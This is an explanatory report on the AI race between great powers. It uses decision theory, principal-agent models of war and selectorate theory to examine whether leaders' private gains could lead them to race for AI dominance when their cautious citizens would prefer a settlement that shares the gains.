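# Leaders' Private Gains from AI Dominance and Citizens' Aversion to Risk

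## Sharing the gains from AI, and who decides for a country

In a race for AI dominance, countries, chiefly the United States and China, compete to develop highly capable artificial intelligence first, hoping to gain lasting economic or military superiority. Analysts usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human thinking. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that the first country to succeed might set standards, open new markets and gain military leverage. They also warn that haste could produce a system nobody controls, or a war between great powers.

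The alternative to racing is a settlement that guarantees each country a share of the gains from advanced AI. Racing is a gamble that could end in victory, defeat or catastrophe. Economics offers a reason to expect countries to prefer the settlement. Each extra unit of resources adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. For example, a thousand dollars does more for someone who needs it to buy food than for a billionaire. Someone with these preferences will keep a moderate fortune rather than risk it on an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount, because the loss would hurt more than the gain would help.

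### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, applied this idea to AI in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss. Ordinary growth changes little. If the stock grows by half and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up with far less than it had at the start, so both have good reason to fight. Drexler then supposes that AI-driven automation multiplies the stock a thousandfold. A party with a tenth of the new total would be much richer than it is today, and the extra utility of having nearly everything rather than a reasonable share would be small compared with the gain both can have. Trying to take nearly everything would still provoke conflict. Given that risk, Drexler concludes that greed has a negative expected return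 and that each party does best to aim for an outcome the others find roughly fair. He calls the region of such outcomes "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

Drexler qualified the argument in August 2024, in an essay for his newsletter *AI Prospects* also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Some people want things that growth cannot supply, such as a higher place than their neighbours. Drexler thinks abundance softens that wish to some degree, since everyone can live well even when gaps in wealth are large. But the value that people place on power over others, he writes, "remains problematic". In a later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that abundance addresses motivation but not security, because a rival can turn its resources against a neighbour however rich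 both are. For security, he looks to verification and defensive weapons.

### A worked example

Take two countries that each hold half of today's resources, and let the total grow 1,000-fold. Measure a country's utility by the natural logarithm of its new holding divided by its present one, so that today's position scores zero and every doubling adds the same amount. A settlement gives each country half of the new total. A country that races takes 90% if it wins and keeps 10% if it loses. (Leave catastrophe out for the moment.)

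| Outcome | Share of the new total | Multiple of today's holding | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 50% | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| Race and win | 90% | 1,800 | 7.50 |
| Race and lose | 10% | 200 | 5.30 |

Winning adds 0.59 to what the settlement would bring. Losing takes away 1.61. Racing therefore pays only if the chance of winning is high enough for the small gain to outweigh the larger loss, and the lowest such chance is the break-even win probability. It equals the drop from settling to losing, divided by the whole distance between winning and losing:

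(6.91 − 5.30) ÷ (7.50 − 5.30) = 0.73

A country that valued resources linearly, so that the second trillion counted for as much as the first, would break even at a win probability of (1,000 − 200) ÷ (1,800 − 200) = 0.50. It would race at any higher probability, while the logarithmic country would need a nearly three-in-four chance of winning. The shares are invented, and the result depends on them. If the loser kept only 1%, the logarithmic country's break-even probability would rise to 0.87.

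The factor of 1,000 has no effect on the 0.73. With logarithmic utility, growth adds the same amount to all three outcomes and cancels out, so two countries fighting over the same shares of today's resources would arrive at the same figure. But abundance does change how much a country loses if the growth is destroyed. Suppose a country is sure of its 90% unless the attempt sets off a conflict that wipes out all the growth and leaves the country with what it holds now. If the total were going to grow by only half, the country should accept up to a 59% chance of that conflict. With 1,000-fold growth, it should accept only about 8%. Drexler's argument is strongest here, and it fits his wording in the later synthesis that abundance cannot end competition but can "blunt incentives for existential gambles".

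He also knows that the logarithm is only a rough guide to how people value wealth. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he points out that it treats going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as equal to going from $100 million to $200 million, while most people would care far more about the first. If he is right, the true curve flattens faster than the logarithm, which implies more caution. A standard curve with twice the relative risk aversion, for example, gives a break-even win probability of 0.90. But he adds in the same footnote that decision-makers have to be judging a single large leap from where they stand today. If the leap comes as many small steps, each step may look like an ordinary contest over shares, and the prospect of abundance may never influence anyone's decision. Competition over this year's chips and next year's budget looks more like a series of small steps.

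In another essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler uses illustrative payoffs to compare cooperating with seeking dominance. Each side gets 95 if both cooperate; a side that achieves dominance gets 100, and its victim gets −100. With those payoffs, seeking dominance at the risk of defeat is as good as cooperating only if the chance of success is 97.5%. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the five-point gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred soil. This matters because a decision-maker who valued victory at 300 would gamble at slightly worse than even odds.

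### The leader as the country's agent

So far this report has treated a country as one person with one set of preferences, which leaves open whose enjoyment should count in the sum. The formal models of the AI race make the same simplification. Abraham and colleagues have two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of development, and they acknowledge leaving out "nuanced country dynamics". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states are rational actors that put survival first, and conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest if the state considers losing control bad enough. They note that their model leaves out domestic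 politics, in which an American governing party that faces a presidential election every four years is also playing a game to keep power, and its short-term moves may run against the country's long-term interest.

Drexler remarks that "institutions are not monoliths", and he wants policies acceptable to the American military and the Chinese Communist Party as well as to billionaires and the rural poor. But the obstacles to cooperation that he lists in *Coercive Cooperation* are gaps in knowledge, institutional inertia and lack of trust. He does not include the possibility that a leader understands the bargain but does better by refusing it.

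Immanuel Kant described a leader of roughly that kind in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that citizens will hesitate to go to war if their consent is required, because they must fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who is "proprietor and not a member of the state" gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses, so he can decide on war as lightly as on a party and leave diplomats to justify it.

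Kant used "republic" to mean a representative government whose executive is separate from its legislature, and he classed direct democracy as a form of despotism. He held that the fewer rulers a state had, the closer it was to becoming a republic through gradual reform. His claim about war concerns who bears the burdens and whose consent counts, not whether elections bring peace, so it applies to any government in which those who decide on war are not those who suffer from it. How well it carries over to AI depends on the kind of loss. A ruler who lost a bid for dominance might still live comfortably, but would die with everyone else if an AI system killed all humans.

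Economists and political scientists call this kind of difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and the two want different things. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) uses the theory to analyse officials who delegate work to AI systems. It lists as a standard assumption that the principal cannot observe the agent's actions directly and has to infer performance from outcomes. This is a problem for citizens judging a leader's conduct in an AI race, because the outcome might arrive too late for them to correct anything. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli treat the leader as the agent and the country as the principal, and they call the mismatch between the leader's stakes and the country's political bias.

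The mismatch comes from private payoffs, which are personal gains or losses that a leader does not share with citizens, such as office, wealth, glory or safety. Democratic leaders have them too. *Some recommendations for aligning the decision to go to war*, a forum summary of a book by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, reports that posterity tends to think better of American presidents who presided over wars. The correlation does not prove that any president fought for his reputation, but it suggests that a president can improve his reputation by going to war. Private payoffs can also make a leader more careful than the public. Jackson and Morelli describe a politician who fears losing office after a defeat and so gives too much weight to the losses from war.

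In the worked example, a private reward for victory raises the leader's utility from winning above the citizens' 7.50, and a private loss from settling lowers the leader's utility from settling below the citizens' 6.91. Either change brings the leader's break-even win probability below the citizens' 0.73. A private punishment for defeat lowers the leader's utility from losing below 5.30, which raises the leader's break-even probability.

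A leader's private payoff from winning depends partly on whether the gains are excludable, meaning that somebody can withhold them from chosen people. Money, land and government posts are excludable, while a non-excludable good such as national defence reaches everyone once anybody provides it. If a victorious country took its extra 40% of the world's resources in excludable form, its leader could keep much of it for a circle of supporters, though the size of the circle a leader needs varies by regime. Harms can also be non-excludable. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) classes existential risk from AI this way, which means that no ruler can be exempt, but also notes that prospective winners may see a race as "a rational pursuit of dominance". A leader might expect to keep an outsized share of the gains while facing the same chance of extinction as everyone else.

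### What the evidence can show

A cautious society can therefore, in principle, have a leader who races for AI dominance. No study directly tests whether this happens in practice, or whether it happens more where one person or a small group holds power than where a leader answers to a broad electorate. Nobody has yet won AI dominance, and no government has had to choose between a bid for it and a guaranteed share of the gains, so researchers have to rely on evidence from related situations.

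Formal models can show what follows from a given set of payoffs, but not whether real leaders have those payoffs, and the 0.73 above depends on shares chosen for convenience. Surveys provide some evidence on whether citizens are cautious. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and few people have had reason to think hard about how a settlement would benefit them or how losing a race would hurt them. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that public concern may not change policy.

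Statistical studies of leaders and war use real decisions with lives at stake, and enough of them to compare types of regimes and leaders. But regimes differ in more than their leaders' incentives, and war is an imperfect stand-in for an AI race. Almost no past war carried a serious chance that the winner's own weapon would kill the winner. Cases in which rulers limited their weapons in return for a promise of survival are closer to the choice between racing and settling, but they are few and mostly involve weak states under pressure from strong ones.

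The way governments already use AI shows which benefits rulers seek first, but a ruler may want better surveillance without wanting to risk the country for dominance. The only evidence about both the right people and the right technology is what today's leaders say and do, and it is hard to interpret. Heavy spending on AI looks the same whether a leader wants personal power, fears a rival, or thinks the danger is small.

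## Models of a leader who gains more from winning than the country does

In their 2007 article, Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias, B, as the share of the spoils of war he would control divided by the share of the country's present wealth he already controls. A president who controls a millionth of the national wealth and would control three millionths of the spoils has a B of 3. A dictator who controls a fifth of the wealth and would keep three fifths of the spoils also has a B of 3. If the dictator would keep only a fifth of the spoils, his B is 1, and he weighs gains against losses in the same proportion as the country does because he has a lot of his own wealth to lose. Jackson and Morelli assume, but do not derive, that democracies have less biased leaders on average. They also count power and personal recognition as spoils, so a leader who takes no money can still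 have a high B.

### When a biased leader attacks

Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a further fraction G from the loser. In one example, Jackson and Morelli set C at 0.1 and G at 0.4. War then destroys 10 of each country's wealth, whoever wins. Each country also has an even chance of gaining or losing 40, which is an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 20, so war leaves each country 10 worse off on average. A leader with bias B multiplies the expected gain of 20 by B but does not multiply the expected losses, which total 30. He attacks if 20B is greater than 30, that is, if B is above 1.5.

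If a country's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, so that a country with two thirds of the combined wealth wins two wars in three, a leader attacks when

(B − 1) × G × (the rival's share of the two countries' combined wealth) > C

When B is 1, the left side is zero, so an unbiased leader never attacks. A biased leader is more tempted to attack a rich rival than a poor one, even though the rich rival is harder to beat. With the same C and G, a leader whose country holds only a fifth of the combined wealth attacks if B is above 1.31, knowing that the country will probably lose.

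In a model where the richer country always wins, even an unbiased leader will attack a poorer neighbour whenever the spoils exceed the cost of war. AI competition could resemble this case if a small lead turned out to be decisive.

### Paying a rival not to fight

A threatened country can offer money, territory or trade terms to avoid a war. Jackson and Morelli call any such concession a transfer. If one of the two countries with wealth of 100 has an unbiased leader and the other has a leader with a B of 3, the unbiased leader expects to lose 10 by fighting, so he will give up to 10 for peace. The biased leader puts the gains from war at 60 and the losses at 30, so war is worth 30 to him. He also values a transfer at three times its size, because Jackson and Morelli assume that he keeps the same share of it as he would of plunder. A transfer of 10 is therefore worth 30 to him, which is just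 enough to prevent war.

If G rises to 0.6, the biased leader wants about 17, his neighbour still offers no more than 10, and they fight. If C rises to 0.2 instead, with G back at 0.4, he will accept about 7 from a neighbour willing to pay as much as 20. With equal wealth, even odds and biases of 1 and 3, transfers prevent war when C/G is between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25, the prize is so large compared with the destruction that the most his neighbour would pay is not enough to satisfy the biased leader. Above 1, the biased leader does not want to attack even without a payment.

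Two unbiased leaders can always find a suitable payment if both keep their word, because war destroys wealth they could have divided. When each leader has a B of 3, they cannot find one, and both would rather fight whenever C/G is below 1.

How much the biased leader would want depends on who gets the payment. If he could not divert it, and valued it at the same rate as the rest of the country's wealth, he would want 30 instead of 10, and his neighbour would refuse. An AI settlement that spread its benefits evenly among citizens would be a payment of this kind, so it could be generous to the country and still fail to persuade the leader.

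Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* models a government that favours a group that profits from war over a group that profits from peace. If the government can move wealth between them without losing any, it chooses peace however strongly it favours the war group, because peace leaves more to divide and the government can compensate that group afterwards. Favouritism leads to war only when the transfer itself wastes value, for example through the costs of taxation or because the payment would look bad to the public. Soldiers' families might object to a tax that compensates arms manufacturers for a cancelled war.

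### When nobody can enforce the promise

These bargains depend on the leader keeping the peace after he accepts a payment. If nothing enforces the deal, he can take the money and then decide whether to attack. The payment makes war less attractive because his target is poorer and he has more to lose, but it may also improve his chance of winning. In an example from Jackson and Morelli, the threatened country is willing to pay 10. If that payment raises the aggressor's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, he takes it and attacks. A payment of 8 keeps the peace if it hardly changes his chance of winning.

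Even unbiased leaders can fail to agree in these conditions. Suppose one country has wealth of 25, another has 20, and the richer country is certain to win a war. With C at 0.1 and G at 0.4, the poorer country would give up as much as 10 to avoid defeat. That would leave it with 10 and the richer country with 35. War would then cost the richer country 3.5 and bring in 4, so it would attack anyway. The same could happen under an AI settlement if a country received its share as computing power or research that it could use to break the agreement and win.

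Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that rivals' inability to make credible commitments is central to explaining war. He argues that theories based on what rivals do not know about each other explain long conflicts poorly, and he traces preventive war and pre-emptive attack to the same commitment problem. A race between two countries is therefore weak evidence that either leader is biased, since both may be serving their citizens faithfully but have no reason to trust each other.

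### Why citizens may choose a hawk

Jackson and Morelli also consider which leader an unbiased citizen would want. The citizen wants a leader who shares his preferences if transfers are impossible, but a hawk may be more useful if transfers are possible and enforceable. In the example with C at 0.1 and G at 0.4, a country whose leader has a B of 3 collects 10 without fighting from a neighbour with an unbiased leader. The neighbour would gain nothing by choosing a hawk too, because the resulting war would also cost it 10 on average.

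However, citizens can misjudge the prize. Suppose they choose a leader before they know whether G will be 0.4 or 0.6. A leader with a B of 3 collects 10 in the first case and goes to war in the second. A milder leader with a B of 2 avoids war in both cases but collects only 5 if G is 0.4. Citizens do better with the more hawkish leader as long as the chance of the larger prize is below 20%, so they would knowingly accept almost a one-in-five risk of a war they do not want. The value of AI dominance is at least as hard to judge in advance, and an electorate that picks a hawk may be hoping for a better settlement.

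### Private payoffs and caution together

The leaders in this model care only about average wealth, so diminishing marginal utility does not affect their decisions. Bias and risk aversion are therefore separate factors, and they can have opposite effects. If the leader instead has logarithmic utility over what he personally controls, with C at 0.1 and G at 0.4, the bias needed for an attack rises from 1.5 to 2.75, so risk aversion discourages an attack but does not rule it out.

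The same can happen in the example of two countries dividing a 1,000-fold increase in resources, where citizens prefer racing to a settlement only if the chance of winning is above 0.73. Let b be the leader's private payoff from winning, d his private loss from losing and s his private loss from settling, all measured in the same units of utility as before. Winning then brings him 7.50 + b, losing brings 5.30 − d, and settling brings 6.91 − s. His break-even win probability is

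(1.61 + d − s) ÷ (2.20 + b + d)

One unit of utility is what a person gains when his wealth grows about 2.7 times. Three units correspond to a twentyfold change.

| Private payoffs | Leader's break-even win probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| b = 1 | 0.50 |
| b = 1, d = 3 | 0.74 |
| b = 1, d = 3, s = 3 | 0.26 |

These values illustrate the formula and do not estimate what any real leader stands to gain or lose.

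A private reward of one unit is enough to make a cautious leader behave as if he had no aversion to risk. Money could provide that much if victory multiplied his share of the country's wealth by 2.7. For money to provide three units, his share would have to grow twentyfold, so a reward that large more plausibly involves office, freedom or life.

A private loss of three units from defeat makes the leader almost exactly as cautious as the citizens. The loss has to be nearly three times his reward for winning because, at a win probability of 0.73, he would receive the reward nearly three times as often as he suffered the loss.

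In the last row, the leader loses three units whether he settles or is defeated, so he can avoid the loss only by winning. He now races at a one-in-four chance of success, although he is exactly as averse to risk as his citizens. If he lost 1.61 units more by settling than by being defeated, he would race even with no chance of winning.

The formula also shows how large a payment would change the leader's mind. With b at 1, no other private payoffs and a 60% chance of winning, he would race and the citizens would not. He would settle if doing so made him personally 36% richer, which a country growing a thousandfold could easily afford if it could find an acceptable way to pay him. With d and s both at 3, the settlement would have to make him about eight times richer. Reducing s directly might be simpler, and promising a ruler that he will survive a settlement is meant to do that.

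### Gambling for resurrection

Voters can make defeat a private loss for leaders by removing those who fail. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse this threat when a head of government knows far more about a foreign conflict than the public does. Voters cannot tell whether an intervention looked sensible at the time, so they judge it by its outcome, and some leaders lose office after making the best decision available. The threat discourages reckless leaders from starting wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, because he would lose office if he stopped. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection and describe it as a side effect of the deterrent.

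An AI race could produce the same incentive. Suppose a country has fallen behind and would keep 10% of the enlarged total if it stopped now. If it presses on, it may catch up and obtain 50%, or fall further behind and keep 5%. Citizens with logarithmic utility should press on only if the chance of catching up is above 30%. Now suppose that the leader will lose office unless the country catches up, and that losing office would lower his utility by three units. He will press on at any chance above 13%. Because he loses office whether he stops or fails, the penalty makes catching up much more attractive without widening the gap between stopping and failing. A harsher penalty would lead him to press on at an even lower chance of success.

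If voters forgave a leader who stopped and punished only one who pressed on and failed, the same leader would need a 70% chance of catching up before pressing on. Elections can therefore do much to correct a leader's private incentives when voters reward a timely retreat. But a public that judges by outcomes may see a sensible retreat as one more failure. According to *Peace at What Price?*, a book on how leaders end wars, leaders who can credibly be linked to the decision to fight are more likely to be punished if they fail to win. A successor who did not start the AI race might therefore find it easier to stop.

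A leader can have reason to gamble even when no information is hidden. In the model in *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), everyone knows how the conflict is going, and leaders care only about staying in power. The people who choose the leader are more likely to support him when the outcome is good, and he needs a majority of them. With 200 such people, the model gives a leader an 8% chance of staying in power if his country obtains 40% of the disputed stakes. An even gamble between 30% and 50% has the same average result for the country but raises his chance to 25%. A leader whose country is heading for 60% has the opposite incentive, because an even gamble between 50% and 70% would reduce his chance from 92% to 75%.

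Goemans and Fey apply this model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its leaders needed a peace good enough to satisfy their supporters at home, and Britain would not offer one. They chose unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. We cannot tell from one case how often leaders gamble like this, but it is hard to attribute this gamble to ignorance of the danger.

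### How elections can favour hawks

Elections can also push leaders towards confrontation before anything has gone wrong. *A Model of Conflict and Leadership* (Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak, 2022) finds a "hawkish drift" even when a politician and the voters agree about what is worth fighting for. In the model, an elected leader decides how much land to keep in a dispute with insurgents. Keeping more land provokes more violence, but an able leader can contain violence more easily. Voters can see how much land the leader keeps but not how able he is, so they take a hard line as a sign of ability and re-elect only leaders who keep at least a certain amount. Leaders who want to stay in office then keep more land than voters would want if they knew the leaders' ability.

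In one numerical example, a leader's ability runs from 0 to 1 and another term in office is worth 0.2 to him. Voters who knew that his ability was 0.5 would want him to keep 1.5 units of land, but he keeps about 1.69 because that is the standard for re-election. If office is worth 0.35, the standard rises to a harsher 1.8. More weak politicians then find it worthwhile to meet the standard, and the lowest ability at which a leader wins re-election falls from 0.22 to 0.13.

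Voters would do better at that point to promise every leader re-election, so that none needed to look tough. But the promise is not credible, because voters who discovered that their leader was weak would want to replace him. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that a neutral body such as the United Nations could help by proposing settlements and committing politicians to them. An outside proposal could similarly help a leader in an AI race, because voters would learn little about his ability if he accepted it.

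Voters may not know a politician's ideology either. Natural hawks then have an advantage, even though voters have no preference for them, because they already want to keep more land and so meet the standard more easily. In an example with mildly hawkish and mildly dovish politicians, a hawk needs an ability of about 0.25 to seek re-election, slightly less than the 0.28 a dove needs.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues contrast this with an older theory by Hess and Orphanides, in which a leader with a weak economy starts a war to prove himself. That theory predicts that conflicts follow the business cycle, whereas hawkish drift should appear whether the economy is strong or weak.

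The model fits an AI race only if voters see a hard line towards a rival as evidence of competence. They might, if they think only a capable government could race without losing control of its systems. But the Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that many Americans could see restraint as the more competent choice, and a leader who wanted to impress those voters would have a reason to slow down. The model's timing applies more easily to an AI race, because its voters also have to decide whether to keep the leader before the harm from his policy arrives.

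## Selectorate theory: how the size of the ruling coalition shapes risk and effort

Selectorate theory offers a reason for Jackson and Morelli's assumption that democracies have less biased leaders. It starts from the number of people a leader has to satisfy to stay in office. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith applied it to war in 1999 and developed it at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

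The theory describes any government, whether a democracy, a monarchy or a military dictatorship, by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine how large the coalition must be. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party members senior enough to help choose or remove a leader, and the coalition a small, powerful group of them.

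Democracies also differ in the size of the coalition a leader needs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a lecture on regime type and war, gives the example of presidential systems, which need larger coalitions than parliamentary systems where each district elects one member. A prime minister in a two-party parliament can govern with just over half the votes in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters.

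In the theory, every leader wants to stay in office. A democratic leader pays for good courts because he has more people to please than a dictator who hands out monopolies, not because he is more public-spirited.

### Paying a few people or everybody

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes a leader with $1,000 to spend. He can buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country, or he can divide the money among his supporters. If he needs 10 supporters, each can have $100, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs 50, each can have $20, which makes the two options equally attractive. If he needs 100, each can have only $10, and they will prefer the public good.

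In selectorate theory, public goods are benefits that no one can be excluded from, such as the rule of law, while private goods are benefits that can be limited to certain people, such as bribes and monopolies. Most policies provide some of both. National defence, for example, protects everyone but also enriches the companies that supply it, and their profits depend on whether the government puts contracts out to bid or gives them to friends.

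Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take another example from the political scientist Robert Bates. Many African governments bought farmers' crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered subsidised loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but the government could choose who got the subsidies.

### Why a large selectorate makes supporters loyal

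The size of the selectorate affects how much a leader must spend to keep his supporters. A challenger can offer to spend the whole budget on the people who help him take power, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them in his coalition afterwards. Once in office, he will rebuild it from the people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. In the model, someone who defects to him has a W/S chance of a lasting place in the coalition, while the incumbent's supporters already have one.

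Suppose a leader has $1,000 a year, needs 10 supporters and pays them only in private goods. Each supporter values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A challenger offers each of them $100 this year. In later years he will pay what the incumbent pays now, but only to the people he keeps.

If the selectorate were no larger than the coalition, defectors would not risk exclusion, and the incumbent would have to match the full $100. With a selectorate of 20, he needs to pay each supporter only about $18 a year, because loyalty and defection are then both worth about $182 over time. A defector would get $100 now and a 50% chance of later payments worth $164. With a selectorate of 1,000, the incumbent can pay each supporter about $10 and keep $899 of his budget.

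A leader can pay patient supporters less. If the supporters in the selectorate of 20 valued a dollar next year at only 50 cents, the leader would have to pay each of them $67 instead of $18. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that patience is therefore not a virtue for the people being ruled. Similarly, insiders who expected most of the wealth from AI to arrive in later years would have more to lose by backing a challenger, so the leader could keep their support for less in the meantime.

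The leader can spend the surplus on himself or save it for a crisis, when his supporters may want compensation. A leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate therefore has the best chance of surviving a failed policy. Democratic leaders have a much smaller surplus. Their coalitions make up a large part of the selectorate, so a defector has a good chance of a place in the next coalition. Most of his benefits are also public goods that he would receive under any leader. If all his benefits were public goods, he could not lose them by changing sides, and the incumbent would have to spend the entire budget.

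### Splitting a budget of 100

In this example, a leader divides 100 units among public goods, private rewards and effort in a contest with another country. Supporters value each by its square root, so they need four times as much to get twice the benefit. Each unit of public goods or effort takes 1 unit of the budget. Giving every coalition member one unit of private reward takes W units, so W is a price here, not a head count. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, use the same square roots and a similar budget to study how leaders' behaviour changes with their time in office.

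| Coalition size (W) | Spending on public goods | Spending on private rewards | Spending on contest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 83 | 8 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 48 | 5 | 48 |

In each row, the leader has divided his spending among all three so that the last unit of money adds equally to his supporters' satisfaction wherever he spends it, and moving money between columns would leave them worse off. Private rewards are so cheap when the coalition is small that most of the budget goes to them. As the coalition grows, they become expensive, and the leader does better to provide things that everyone can enjoy at once.

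Either leader would risk losing office by adopting the other's budget, because a challenger could offer supporters much more. A supporter in the small coalition gets a total benefit of 34.6 from the split in the table, but would get only 20.7 from the large-coalition budget. A supporter in the large coalition gets 14.5, but would get 8.7 from the small-coalition budget.

The example also shows why leaders of large coalitions depend on successful policies. If the effort put into the contest brings no benefit, a supporter in the small coalition loses 8% of what he expected to receive, while a supporter in the large coalition loses 48%. The leader of the small coalition might make up the loss from his reserves, but the leader of the large one has few private rewards to offer and many people to compensate.

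### Choosing wars and fighting them

In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) use this reasoning to make two predictions about war. The first is that democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win, because they are more likely than autocrats to lose office after a defeat. Researchers can check this difference against what happened to leaders after real wars. The second is that once a war begins, democratic leaders are more willing than autocrats to put extra resources into it, because they need to win.

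Together, these predictions offer an explanation of the democratic peace, the pattern in which democracies fight about as often as other states but almost never fight each other. A democracy is an unattractive target because it will fight hard. In a dispute between two democracies, both would fight hard and they cannot both expect to win, so at least one has a strong reason to negotiate.

Whether citizens prefer to race or settle depends on the rival country's effort as well as their own caution. Suppose two countries each have a budget of 100, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. A country with the large coalition in the table has an 85% chance of beating a country with the small one, and a 50% chance against another country with a large coalition. The citizens in the earlier example, who were dividing a 1,000-fold increase in resources, preferred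 racing to a settlement if their chance of winning was above 73%. With the same attitude to risk, they would race against the small-coalition country and settle with the large-coalition one.

Their leader may be more cautious than they are. If he would lose three units of utility by being removed from office after a defeat, and would get no private reward for winning, his break-even win probability rises to 89%. With an 85% chance of winning, he would then settle with the small-coalition rival, even though his citizens would prefer to race. If the country's budget were about 37% larger than its rival's, its chance of winning would pass 89%, and both the leader and the citizens would want to race.

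### What changes in an AI race

Selectorate theory predicts that a democratic leader will hold back when victory is doubtful and invest heavily when it looks likely, so it does not predict that democracies will race less than autocracies. An American president who thought the United States was far ahead in AI would have reason to spend more and reject a settlement. One who thought the United States was level with its rival would have more reason to settle, unless he already expected to lose office and chose to risk continuing the race in the hope that winning would keep him in power.

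If this is right, the best time to negotiate with a democracy might be when its lead is small or uncertain. A rival that understood this would try to stay close and might exaggerate its own progress. But the theory predicts restraint only from leaders who believe they could lose, and leaders can misjudge their chances, so an overconfident democratic leader might race as readily as a dictator and spend more.

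The prediction of restraint also depends on voters noticing a defeat and blaming the leader for it. A war usually ends with a surrender, a retreat or a treaty. An AI race may have no clear moment of defeat, and a leader could spend years describing a growing gap as a temporary setback. He would then lose less personally from defeat than he would in a war, which would make him less cautious.

In the war models, extra effort can only help, but in an AI race a faster pace might increase the chance of losing control of the technology. Protection against that danger is itself a public good, so the theory predicts that a democracy will spend more on safety as well as on the contest. Suppose the leader in the budget example can also spend on making AI safe, and his supporters value safety in the same way as the other benefits. The leader with the large coalition then spends 32 on safety and 32 on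 the contest, while the leader with the small coalition spends about 8 on each.

That result assumes supporters can tell how much safety they are getting. Voters can see a new model or data centre much more easily than they can judge the chance of an accident. If they reward only visible progress, their leader has an incentive to move money from safety to the contest.

A national leader also controls only part of the effort. Where private companies fund AI development themselves, a country may race hard even if its leader never chose to, and a leader who wanted restraint would have to impose it on firms that have their own reasons to continue. Large American investment in AI is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

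### Bausch's simulated leaders

Bausch (2015), in *Democracy, war effort, and the systemic democratic peace*, put the theory into an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many actors follow rules and respond to one another. The simulated leaders bargain over disputes that can turn into wars, then distribute what they have won among their supporters at home and stand for reselection. The assumptions about the selectorate make democratic leaders more accountable than autocrats.

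These rules produced peace between democracies, although Bausch did not require it. They produced no similar peace among autocracies, and a democracy and an autocracy were less likely to go to war than two autocracies were. The United States and China are closer to a mixed pair than to a pair of democracies, so the simulation gives some reason to expect less conflict between them than between two autocracies, but no reason to expect the reliable peace found between democracies.

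Bausch's democratic leaders also spent more on wars than autocrats did, and they won more of them. They spent more than the Nash equilibrium, the level at which neither side could do better by changing its effort alone. In an AI race, similar overspending could lead a democracy to develop the technology faster than its interests justified, even though its leader answered to a broad electorate.

Increasing the share of democracies in the simulated world had no effect on the amount of conflict until the share passed a threshold, after which conflict fell. So one or two more democracies might do little to reduce conflict while most governments still have small coalitions. But Bausch assumed that the simulated leaders are accountable, and real voters may be less attentive.

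### Do the predictions follow from the theory?

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's main results depend on a few "peculiar modeling choices" that its core assumptions do not justify. In their relatively simple models, which keep the core assumptions but avoid those choices, the theory no longer clearly predicts the democratic peace, or that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. Such leaders may, however, be more likely to provide club goods, which a group can share while excluding outsiders.

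One such choice in the budget example is to treat victory as a public good, so effort benefits every supporter in full, however many there are. Suppose instead that each unit of effort yields one unit of spoils, which the coalition divides among its members, and that each member values his share at its square root. The leader with the small coalition now spends 48 on the contest, and the leader with the large coalition spends 8. With equal budgets, the small-coalition country now has the 85% chance of winning. The prediction about effort has reversed, even though the definitions of the selectorate and the winning coalition and the leader's wish to stay in office are unchanged.

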